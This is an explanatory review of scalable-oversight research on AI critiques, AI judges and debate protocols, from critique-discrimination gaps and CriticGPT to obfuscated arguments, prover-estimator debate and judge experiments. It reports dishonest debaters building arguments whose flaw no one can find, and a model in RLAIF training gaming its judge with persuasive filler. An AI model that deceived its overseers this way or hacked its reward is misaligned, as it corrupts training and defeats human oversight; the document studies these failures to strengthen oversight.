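- For critique, the model wrote two answers and criticised both, and they kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. On the summaries, people decided which criticisms were valid.

If half of a model's answers are perfect, at least one of two independent answers will be perfect 75% of the time. An evaluator who always picked the better answer would therefore raise the share of perfect answers from 50% to 75%, while choosing at random would leave it at 50%.

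| Gap | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|
| Discrimination minus generation | The model can tell which of its own answers are worse |
| Critique minus generation | The model's criticisms can help people pick its better answers |
| Discrimination minus critique | The model can detect problems that its criticisms do not convey |

The first gap tests the premise within a single model. Both gaps were consistently positive, except when a model could not do the task at all. Models could therefore improve on their own work by judging it. This does not show that they judge well, since any discrimination better than chance produces a positive gap.

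The third gap was positive for summaries and the logic problem 3-SAT, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. As models improved, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that even large models might have relevant knowledge that they do not put into their critiques. They also noted that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a person who often makes mistakes, and mark the answer down without having found a flaw.

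Leike called the gap on summaries surprisingly small and said that OpenAI had since struggled to produce a clear example of a large one. But Leike was concerned that the gap did not shrink in larger models. If a gap like this persists on harder tasks, people who rely on critiques will miss problems that the model could have detected.

The results from the artificial tasks, including 3-SAT and addition, are weak evidence of how often critiques make evaluation easier. Saunders and colleagues chose those tasks partly because critiques of the answers were easier to check than the answers themselves. They acknowledged that some questions may have no such critiques. For example, evaluating a plan to address climate change may require answering complex economic questions, whose answers may depend on climate predictions.

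### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried critiques on a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model, CriticGPT, with human feedback on its critiques. For most of the training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each one, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

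The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' lower performance mainly to shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

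The model's critiques also included nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than human critiques did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false claims. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and made fewer false claims than the model alone. But these teams were no more thorough than the model alone, so people helped mainly by removing mistakes.

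When serious bugs are rare, a critic's false claims can mislead reviewers or waste their time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports one in 80 of those 100 programs and in 180 of the 900 sound programs. Only 80 of its 260 reports (31%) are correct. A reviewer who trusts every report will reject 180 sound programs, and one who checks every report will have to refute 180 false claims.

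Judging critiques was itself difficult. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they already had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because people disagreed more about critiques of unmodified code. This difficulty is a problem for recursive reward modeling, which relies on the assistant's work being easier to judge than the original task.

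CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating to only 6%. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, since people with critiques rechecked only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

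The code was usually short, and the study did not examine bugs spread across many lines. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a coding model on the improved reviews, so they could not show that catching more bugs leads to better models. They warned that critics might remove some human biases from the training data but introduce new, consistent ones.

Later research has also found that the form of help matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported two studies in which human judges could see the output of an AI system that was usually right but sometimes wrong. It concluded that giving such judges meaningful help is not trivial. A judge who always follows the system will usually be right but will never catch its mistakes.

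*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined fact-checking on sentences where the AI system was less confident. On these sentences, the AI was significantly less accurate than people. Its verdicts could mislead people, but it also supplied search results and verified quotations that they could use even when the verdict was wrong.

### Whether better generators are better evaluators

The premise matters for models as well as people because developers also use AI judges. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 language models by how well they answered users' requests and by how well they judged answers. They scored answering by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and judging by how often each model agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better.

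The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on a more technical set, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. These figures exclude the 51% to 58% of comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. Including them lowered the correlations to 0.74 and 0.79. The higher figures therefore describe comparisons in which GPT-4o was a reasonably stable standard, and these are probably also easier to judge.

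A strong correlation between models' generation and evaluation rankings does not show whether evaluation is easier than generation. Suppose three models answer 30%, 50% and 70% of questions correctly and judge 60%, 75% and 90% of answers correctly. The two rankings match, and every model is better at judging. If the models instead answer 70%, 80% and 90% correctly and judge 55%, 60% and 65% correctly, the rankings still match, but every model is worse at judging. Comparing the study's two scores does not answer the question either, because one is a win rate against another model and the other measures agreement beyond chance.

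Liu and colleagues noted that their measure concerns rankings across models, not the consistency of a single model. Earlier research they reviewed had found that an individual model could be better at either generating or evaluating. West and colleagues found that models can sometimes generate better than they evaluate, while Song and colleagues found that verification is easier on certain tasks. Other researchers found that a model may reject its own answer to a math problem.

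The models that generated the best answers also tended to be the best judges, which supports the concern that cheaper, weaker AI judges will be less accurate.

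## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A critique can help an evaluator only if the critic has found the flaw. Debate depends on this even more, because a judge who can't follow a long argument sees only the part that the opponent disputes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

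### Physics debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the physics well. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would find the debated problems hard. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

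In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked, and honesty had no reliable advantage even when capable judges spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or raised new ones. The researchers added rules as each problem appeared:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers | Each side lists its claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers a single disputed claim |
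| Claims that were each true gave a false impression together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Words changed their meaning when someone challenged them | A debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds |
| Dishonest debaters returned to the same question endlessly | Choosing the next claim costs a debater part of the score |
| Debaters gained by overstating their confidence | The score rewards accurate probabilities, not just wins |
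| One of two claims had to be false, but nobody knew which | Debaters can say how likely one claim is if the other is true |

Cross-examination, the rule about copies, stops a debater from changing whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble from one claim to the next. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds answered in the copy's place.

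The scoring rule discourages debaters from overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the judge picks the better prediction, a debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest opponent who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under the scoring rule, the overconfident debater loses more in the other two cases than it gains in those 98.

None of these rules helped an honest debater who could not find the mistake. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, one researcher argued both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The researcher was fairly sure this was incorrect but could not say which step was wrong.

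Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so a better physicist might have found some of them. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had many other ways to confuse the judge.

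### One false step in a hundred

Building an obfuscated argument takes no special knowledge. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, about as likely to be true as false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Alice then splits each claim in the same way. After seven rounds, she has 128 claims, one of which is false, and she has no more idea than Bob which one it is.

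Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of them necessary and one of them false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, so he can only challenge one at random. He finds the false step 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge examines a correct step and Alice wins, so training would reward her for the false answer.

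A more suspicious judge would not solve the problem, because an honest argument can also have 100 necessary steps. A dishonest Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, just as an honest Bob would. If sound and flawed arguments are equally common, seeing one correct step raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. Even a judge who checked 50 of the steps would miss the flaw half the time.

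Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find are counterexamples to the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bob may have an excellent argument for the opposite conclusion, but it does not show which of Alice's steps is false, and Alice can say that his argument must contain a mistake too. To win, Bob has to find a false step in Alice's argument, which can be far harder than it was for her to write it.

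Barnes and Christiano illustrated the difference with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has prime factors without finding them. Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below a certain number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which one to attack, he could find a factor by repeating this on smaller and smaller ranges, but no publicly known method can factor RSA-2048 in a reasonable time.

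They did not expect this example to defeat debate. A judge might understand that checking the quick test is much easier than factoring the number, so Bob's failure to find an error in Alice's argument means little. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long, with around 30 claims in trees that were less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

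Random challenges work better when an argument's conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false. If 25 of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be false, ten random challenges would find at least one of them about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that debate could verify arguments that are either small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind. For example, an expert may be 90% sure of an answer after years of experience but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

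### What the 2018 paper anticipated

Theorem 1 of the debate paper does not exclude this problem, because it assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could factor RSA-2048 or check every step of any argument. Barnes and Christiano argued that if debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is like NP, except that the judge may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error. Debate would then confirm only what a debater could write out as a complete proof, which is much less than PSPACE.

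Irving and colleagues knew that real systems would fall short of optimal play. They wrote that a model's limited capacity can make a game in which both players see everything behave like one with hidden information. This describes Bob's position well, since he can see the whole argument but not where the flaw is. But they made the remark in a footnote about their choice of game theory terms, and did not discuss there how a liar might exploit it. In their complexity argument, they treat limited capacity as a limit on how strong the systems can be, not as a way for a false answer to win.

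"AI safety via debate" warned that Alice might be much stronger than Bob, and proposed having one network play both sides. This does not help against an obfuscated argument, because Alice does not know where the flaw is either. Irving's 2019 example of the single black swan came closer to this problem, because its two debaters were equally capable but faced tasks of unequal difficulty. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. They showed that people can often create it on purpose, in ordinary language, with arguments that look honest. The 2018 paper anticipated that limited debaters might fail, but not that there might be a general method for making them fail.

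### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of the 2020 report suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so each could search the other's for mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that debates of this kind can work even when the honest debater has limited computing power. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the premise as their motivation: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one."

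"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of her reasoning, including each point where it relies on a human judgment. The other, Bob, names a step he disputes, and the judge checks it. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, only a little more than the reasoning itself. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

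Alice's 100-step argument no longer works under these rules, because she has to break every step into pieces that a person could check, and Bob can then evaluate each piece. To defend her claim about RSA-2048 by ruling out every possible factor, she would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ checks, which is impossible.

The main example in the 2023 paper is a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person could in principle verify the whole contract by reading it carefully, so a debate can settle whether it is sound with a human reading only a few sentences.

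The guarantee does not cover conclusions whose full argument is too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to judge a short version of a computation when the version a human could judge is too long to be feasible. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

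The judge has little to do, and the theorems also cover judges whose answers vary at random. But the debaters need to know how the judge would answer at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected AI systems to learn this during training. If Bob predicts the judge badly, he may challenge a step the judge accepts and miss one the judge would have rejected.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

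*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changed Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, does not require a complete argument. After Bob gives his estimates, Alice picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, by an amount that depends on the size of Bob's error. The debate continues with that claim until a human judges a claim small enough to check.

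In the 100-step example, Bob can say that each step has a 99% chance of being true but that exactly one of them is false. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since she does not know which step is false, her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice also gets a starting reward for giving an answer that Bob considers likely to be true, but he is certain this answer is false. If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice now earns nothing, whereas she nearly always won under the old rules.

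A dishonest Bob could make the same statement about an argument whose 100 steps are all true. Alice could point to any step, but Bob's estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so she would earn very little. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If ρ is low, a few mistakes rarely change the answer.

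| Alice's argument | Fewest false claims that would change the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are true | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| 50 of 99 studies find that a drug works, so most do | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, so most do | 17 of 66 | about 4 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question it raises can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. They also proved that an Alice who answers falsely can expect almost no reward, because some Bob can match her with not much more computing power than she has.

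If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096 of a point, while the final human judgment is worth up to one point. If ρ is 100 and d is still 5, the reward is a trillionth of a point. The proof's bound on Bob's effort also grows eightfold with each extra claim Alice makes at one level. Ten claims at a level multiply the bound by about a billion, so a vote among 99 studies would be infeasible unless Alice could divide it into smaller votes.

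The theorem also applies only on average over many questions, so a liar may still win on some of them. It assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob adapts to it, which may not match how training works. Three of the researchers found an error in the original main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it with a new definition of stability.

The guarantee does not cover correct arguments that have no stable version. The protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered this the safer mistake, and argued that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise judgments. That caution is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but it is a serious loss in mathematics and programming, where a correct result often depends on every step. The theorem also treats the human's judgment of the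 one small claim they see in each debate as correct.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured this in bits. Suppose Alice carries out a computation with a million elementary steps and writes down the result of each one. Bob names a step he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the number of that step and three more for its result and two inputs, or 23 in total. For s steps, the method takes log₂(s) + 3 bits.

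Their main theorem is that a judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n to settle any question of length n that an efficient debate can settle. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer can depend on any part of the question, and that letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

In the paper's practical example, a judge needs only about 20 bits for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for a question of that length. If judging the debate directly would take n² elementary steps, the judge needs about 43 bits. That is still very little, although a person judging a sentence instead of a single logical operation also needs to understand its context.

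These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the 100-step argument, the judge needs to read only seven bits to learn which step Bob names, but Bob still does not know which step to name. The guarantee therefore does not cover obfuscated arguments, except where Bob can find the error by repeating the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among the open problems. Their analysis shows that the judge's reading time need not be the main constraint, so finding the flaw remains the harder problem.

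### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments that prover-estimator debate can handle. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more important claims a higher chance, and the debate continues with that claim.

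Bob can challenge Alice's argument without knowing which claim is false. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her but most do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so checking one at random will expose a false claim more than a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. He can make the same objection to the 100-step argument.

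Suppose a debate has three levels, each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, and ρ is at most 4. The bottom level then has 970,299 claims. A single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so 191 debates expose it at least 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but someone would have to work through all 970,299 claims. The new protocol avoids that work but needs up to 191 human judgments.

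The guarantee is also stronger than prover-estimator debate's. It holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Alice still has to know whether each claim she might have to defend is true, and correct arguments that are too sensitive still lose.

The protocol treats the judge's answers as the truth, so the judge must be very accurate. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 98% of the time. A dishonest Alice might lose only 1.6% of her debates because of her lie, which is less than the judge's error rate. Developers would need to combine several judgments of each claim, which would fail if the judges made the same mistakes.

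Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgment as a black box. If every way of dividing up a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, and the questions at the bottom are all different, checking the claim reliably takes a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ. For three levels of 100 necessary steps, this is about a million judgments, as many as there are claims to check. They suggested that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. It might also use some knowledge of how human judgment works, but they considered it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind that judgment.

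If Bob only has to pick claims at random, a second debater may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. In their alternative, a single system proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly, and the judge spot-checks the human judgments that the computation relied on. If the result would stay the same with up to 5% of those judgments wrong, the judge needs on the order of 20 spot checks in the version that needs the fewest. That version assumes that a dishonest system has limited computing power. Somebody must also be able to write the task down in advance as an explicit computation, which excludes many of the tasks that people find hardest to evaluate.

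Arguments still need to be robust when there is no opponent. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can efficiently verify every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box being right, as in the 100-step argument, the judge has to check them all.

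## Experiments in which weaker judges watch debates

The theorems about debate mostly assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Since 2022, researchers have tested how accurately people and AI models judge debates between debaters who know more or reason better than the judges.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) first tested debates with one turn per side, then debates with two. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

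*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports later experiments in which people debated questions about a story that they had read and the judges had not. Debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help the judges. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

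Stronger AI debaters helped judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where each debater produced 16 versions of an argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then reported that training models to debate made judges more accurate, the first such result. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

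These results are weaker evidence for the premise than they appear, because hiding the text from the judge mainly tests whether debaters can supply evidence. Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around. One debater says the ship was low on fuel and quotes the line where the engineer reports this. The judge can now answer correctly, but reading the story would have been enough. A judge who has read the story and still misunderstands the captain's motives needs help with reasoning, which a quotation may not provide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore called missing information a poor proxy for a gap in ability.

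Hiding the story from the judge does represent one real difficulty, a lack of time. A reviewer with an hour to check a million lines of code is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story, and would benefit from an opposing debater who quotes the relevant line.

Debate's benefit mostly disappeared when judges could see all the material. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks of this kind in mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, debate had only a small advantage over consultancy and was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. It could make judges less accurate when they were much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and the debaters were the same model.

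Comparisons with consultancy also depend on who chooses the adviser's side. An adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time will often mislead the judge, which makes debate look better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points on claims about COVID-19, where the experimenters assigned the adviser's side at random. Debate's advantage was 3.8 points on claims about climate change, where the adviser chose a side and was right 92.5% of the time. The topics may account for part of this difference.

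### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided both problems. A proposer model solved a task and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the task and the full solution, and neither debater had to defend an assigned answer. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

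They scored the judges with macro-F1, because a judge can be fairly accurate just by approving everything. The measure calculates a score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", and averages them. For either verdict, the score is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, b the number of times the judge gave it wrongly, and c the number of times the judge should have given it but did not.

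Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves them all is 70% accurate, but has an F1 score of 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones is 80% accurate and has F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.76. Ten points of accuracy can correspond to 35 points of macro-F1, so gains on the two measures can't be compared directly.

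Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
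| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy improved.

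The most important result for the premise is that all the debaters were better at evaluation than at generation. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A model that approved all its own solutions would judge correctly about as often as it solved the problems, so these models were detecting some of their own errors. Debate did not help in two of the pairings, even though evaluation was easier than generation there too.

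Debate helped when the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when reading the solution alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so it had little to add. The judges that benefited from debate also checked the critic's claims, while the others tended to summarise what each side had said.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The judges had therefore acquired roughly the critic's ability, but they did not combine it with their own to do much better. This suggests that the critic's ability limits how well the judge can do in this kind of debate.

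Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With debate, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected almost the same share of correct ones. This is the more valuable improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the system for producing it.

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit did not come simply from more computation. These judges gained from an independent check rather than from a long exchange. The experiment therefore supports critiques more directly than it supports the recursive form of debate, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim.

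Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's willingness to check were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about the work, pointed out that each debater and its judge came from the same family of models. Related models might understand each other's arguments unusually well, but they might also miss the same errors.

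Jiang and colleagues found no benefit from standard debate on expert-level questions. They selected questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and at least one was right. When the advisers had to defend their first answers, AI judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the advisers worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. But the judge mostly accepts whatever the advisers agree on, so this method depends more on the advisers than on the judge. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the advisers were generally reliable, which debate's designers did not want to take for granted.

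### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People may respond to debates differently from AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments across five experimental conditions. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair of statements, the true one was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market, and the false one was that the policy only supported exploratory research.

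About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They chose between the two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but this does not show that debate was better than consultancy by the same amount. The debate group started ten points lower and finished nine points higher, and with groups of this size a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily arise by chance.

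The final accuracy is also low in absolute terms, so although debate made evaluation easier, it did not make it reliable. People who had read a debate still got more than two in five questions wrong, while guessing would get half wrong.

Judges' verdicts were somewhat more reliable when they were confident. Among people who judged alone or later discussed the question in a group, 61.3% of the verdicts given after reading the debate were correct. Of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. If developers kept only the confident verdicts, they would have no feedback on most questions and wrong feedback on a quarter of the rest.

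Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions to adopt a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from an honest debater and could still be misled by a dishonest one.

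Debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them, as the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma too far behind. The human results are harder to fit into this pattern, because people presumably knew the least about these topics yet still benefited. Carro and colleagues considered the explanation tentative because they had not deliberately varied the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

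### Training against an AI judge

The 2018 debate proposal was mainly about training debaters. Training is a harder test than judging a fixed set of debates because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate with a weaker judge on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the model under training also played a critic, which received a higher reward the less often the judge accepted the solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

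Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it filled its solutions with text meant to influence the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

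| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Its stability matters more in practice because, on tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that does not become harmful if they train for too long.

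This worked only with restrictions on the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling the critic to be honest was not enough, because it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

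Simpler ways of helping the judge made results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then declined faster.

Another experiment compared a critic's ability to recognise mistakes with its ability to explain them. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues thought the judge might be too inconsistent to provide a useful training signal, or might change its verdict too rarely. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between discrimination and critique on summaries.

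The form of the question may also have limited the benefit. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A critic might prove that one step is wrong, but the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure. Leike and colleagues had recognised this difficulty with yes-or-no questions.

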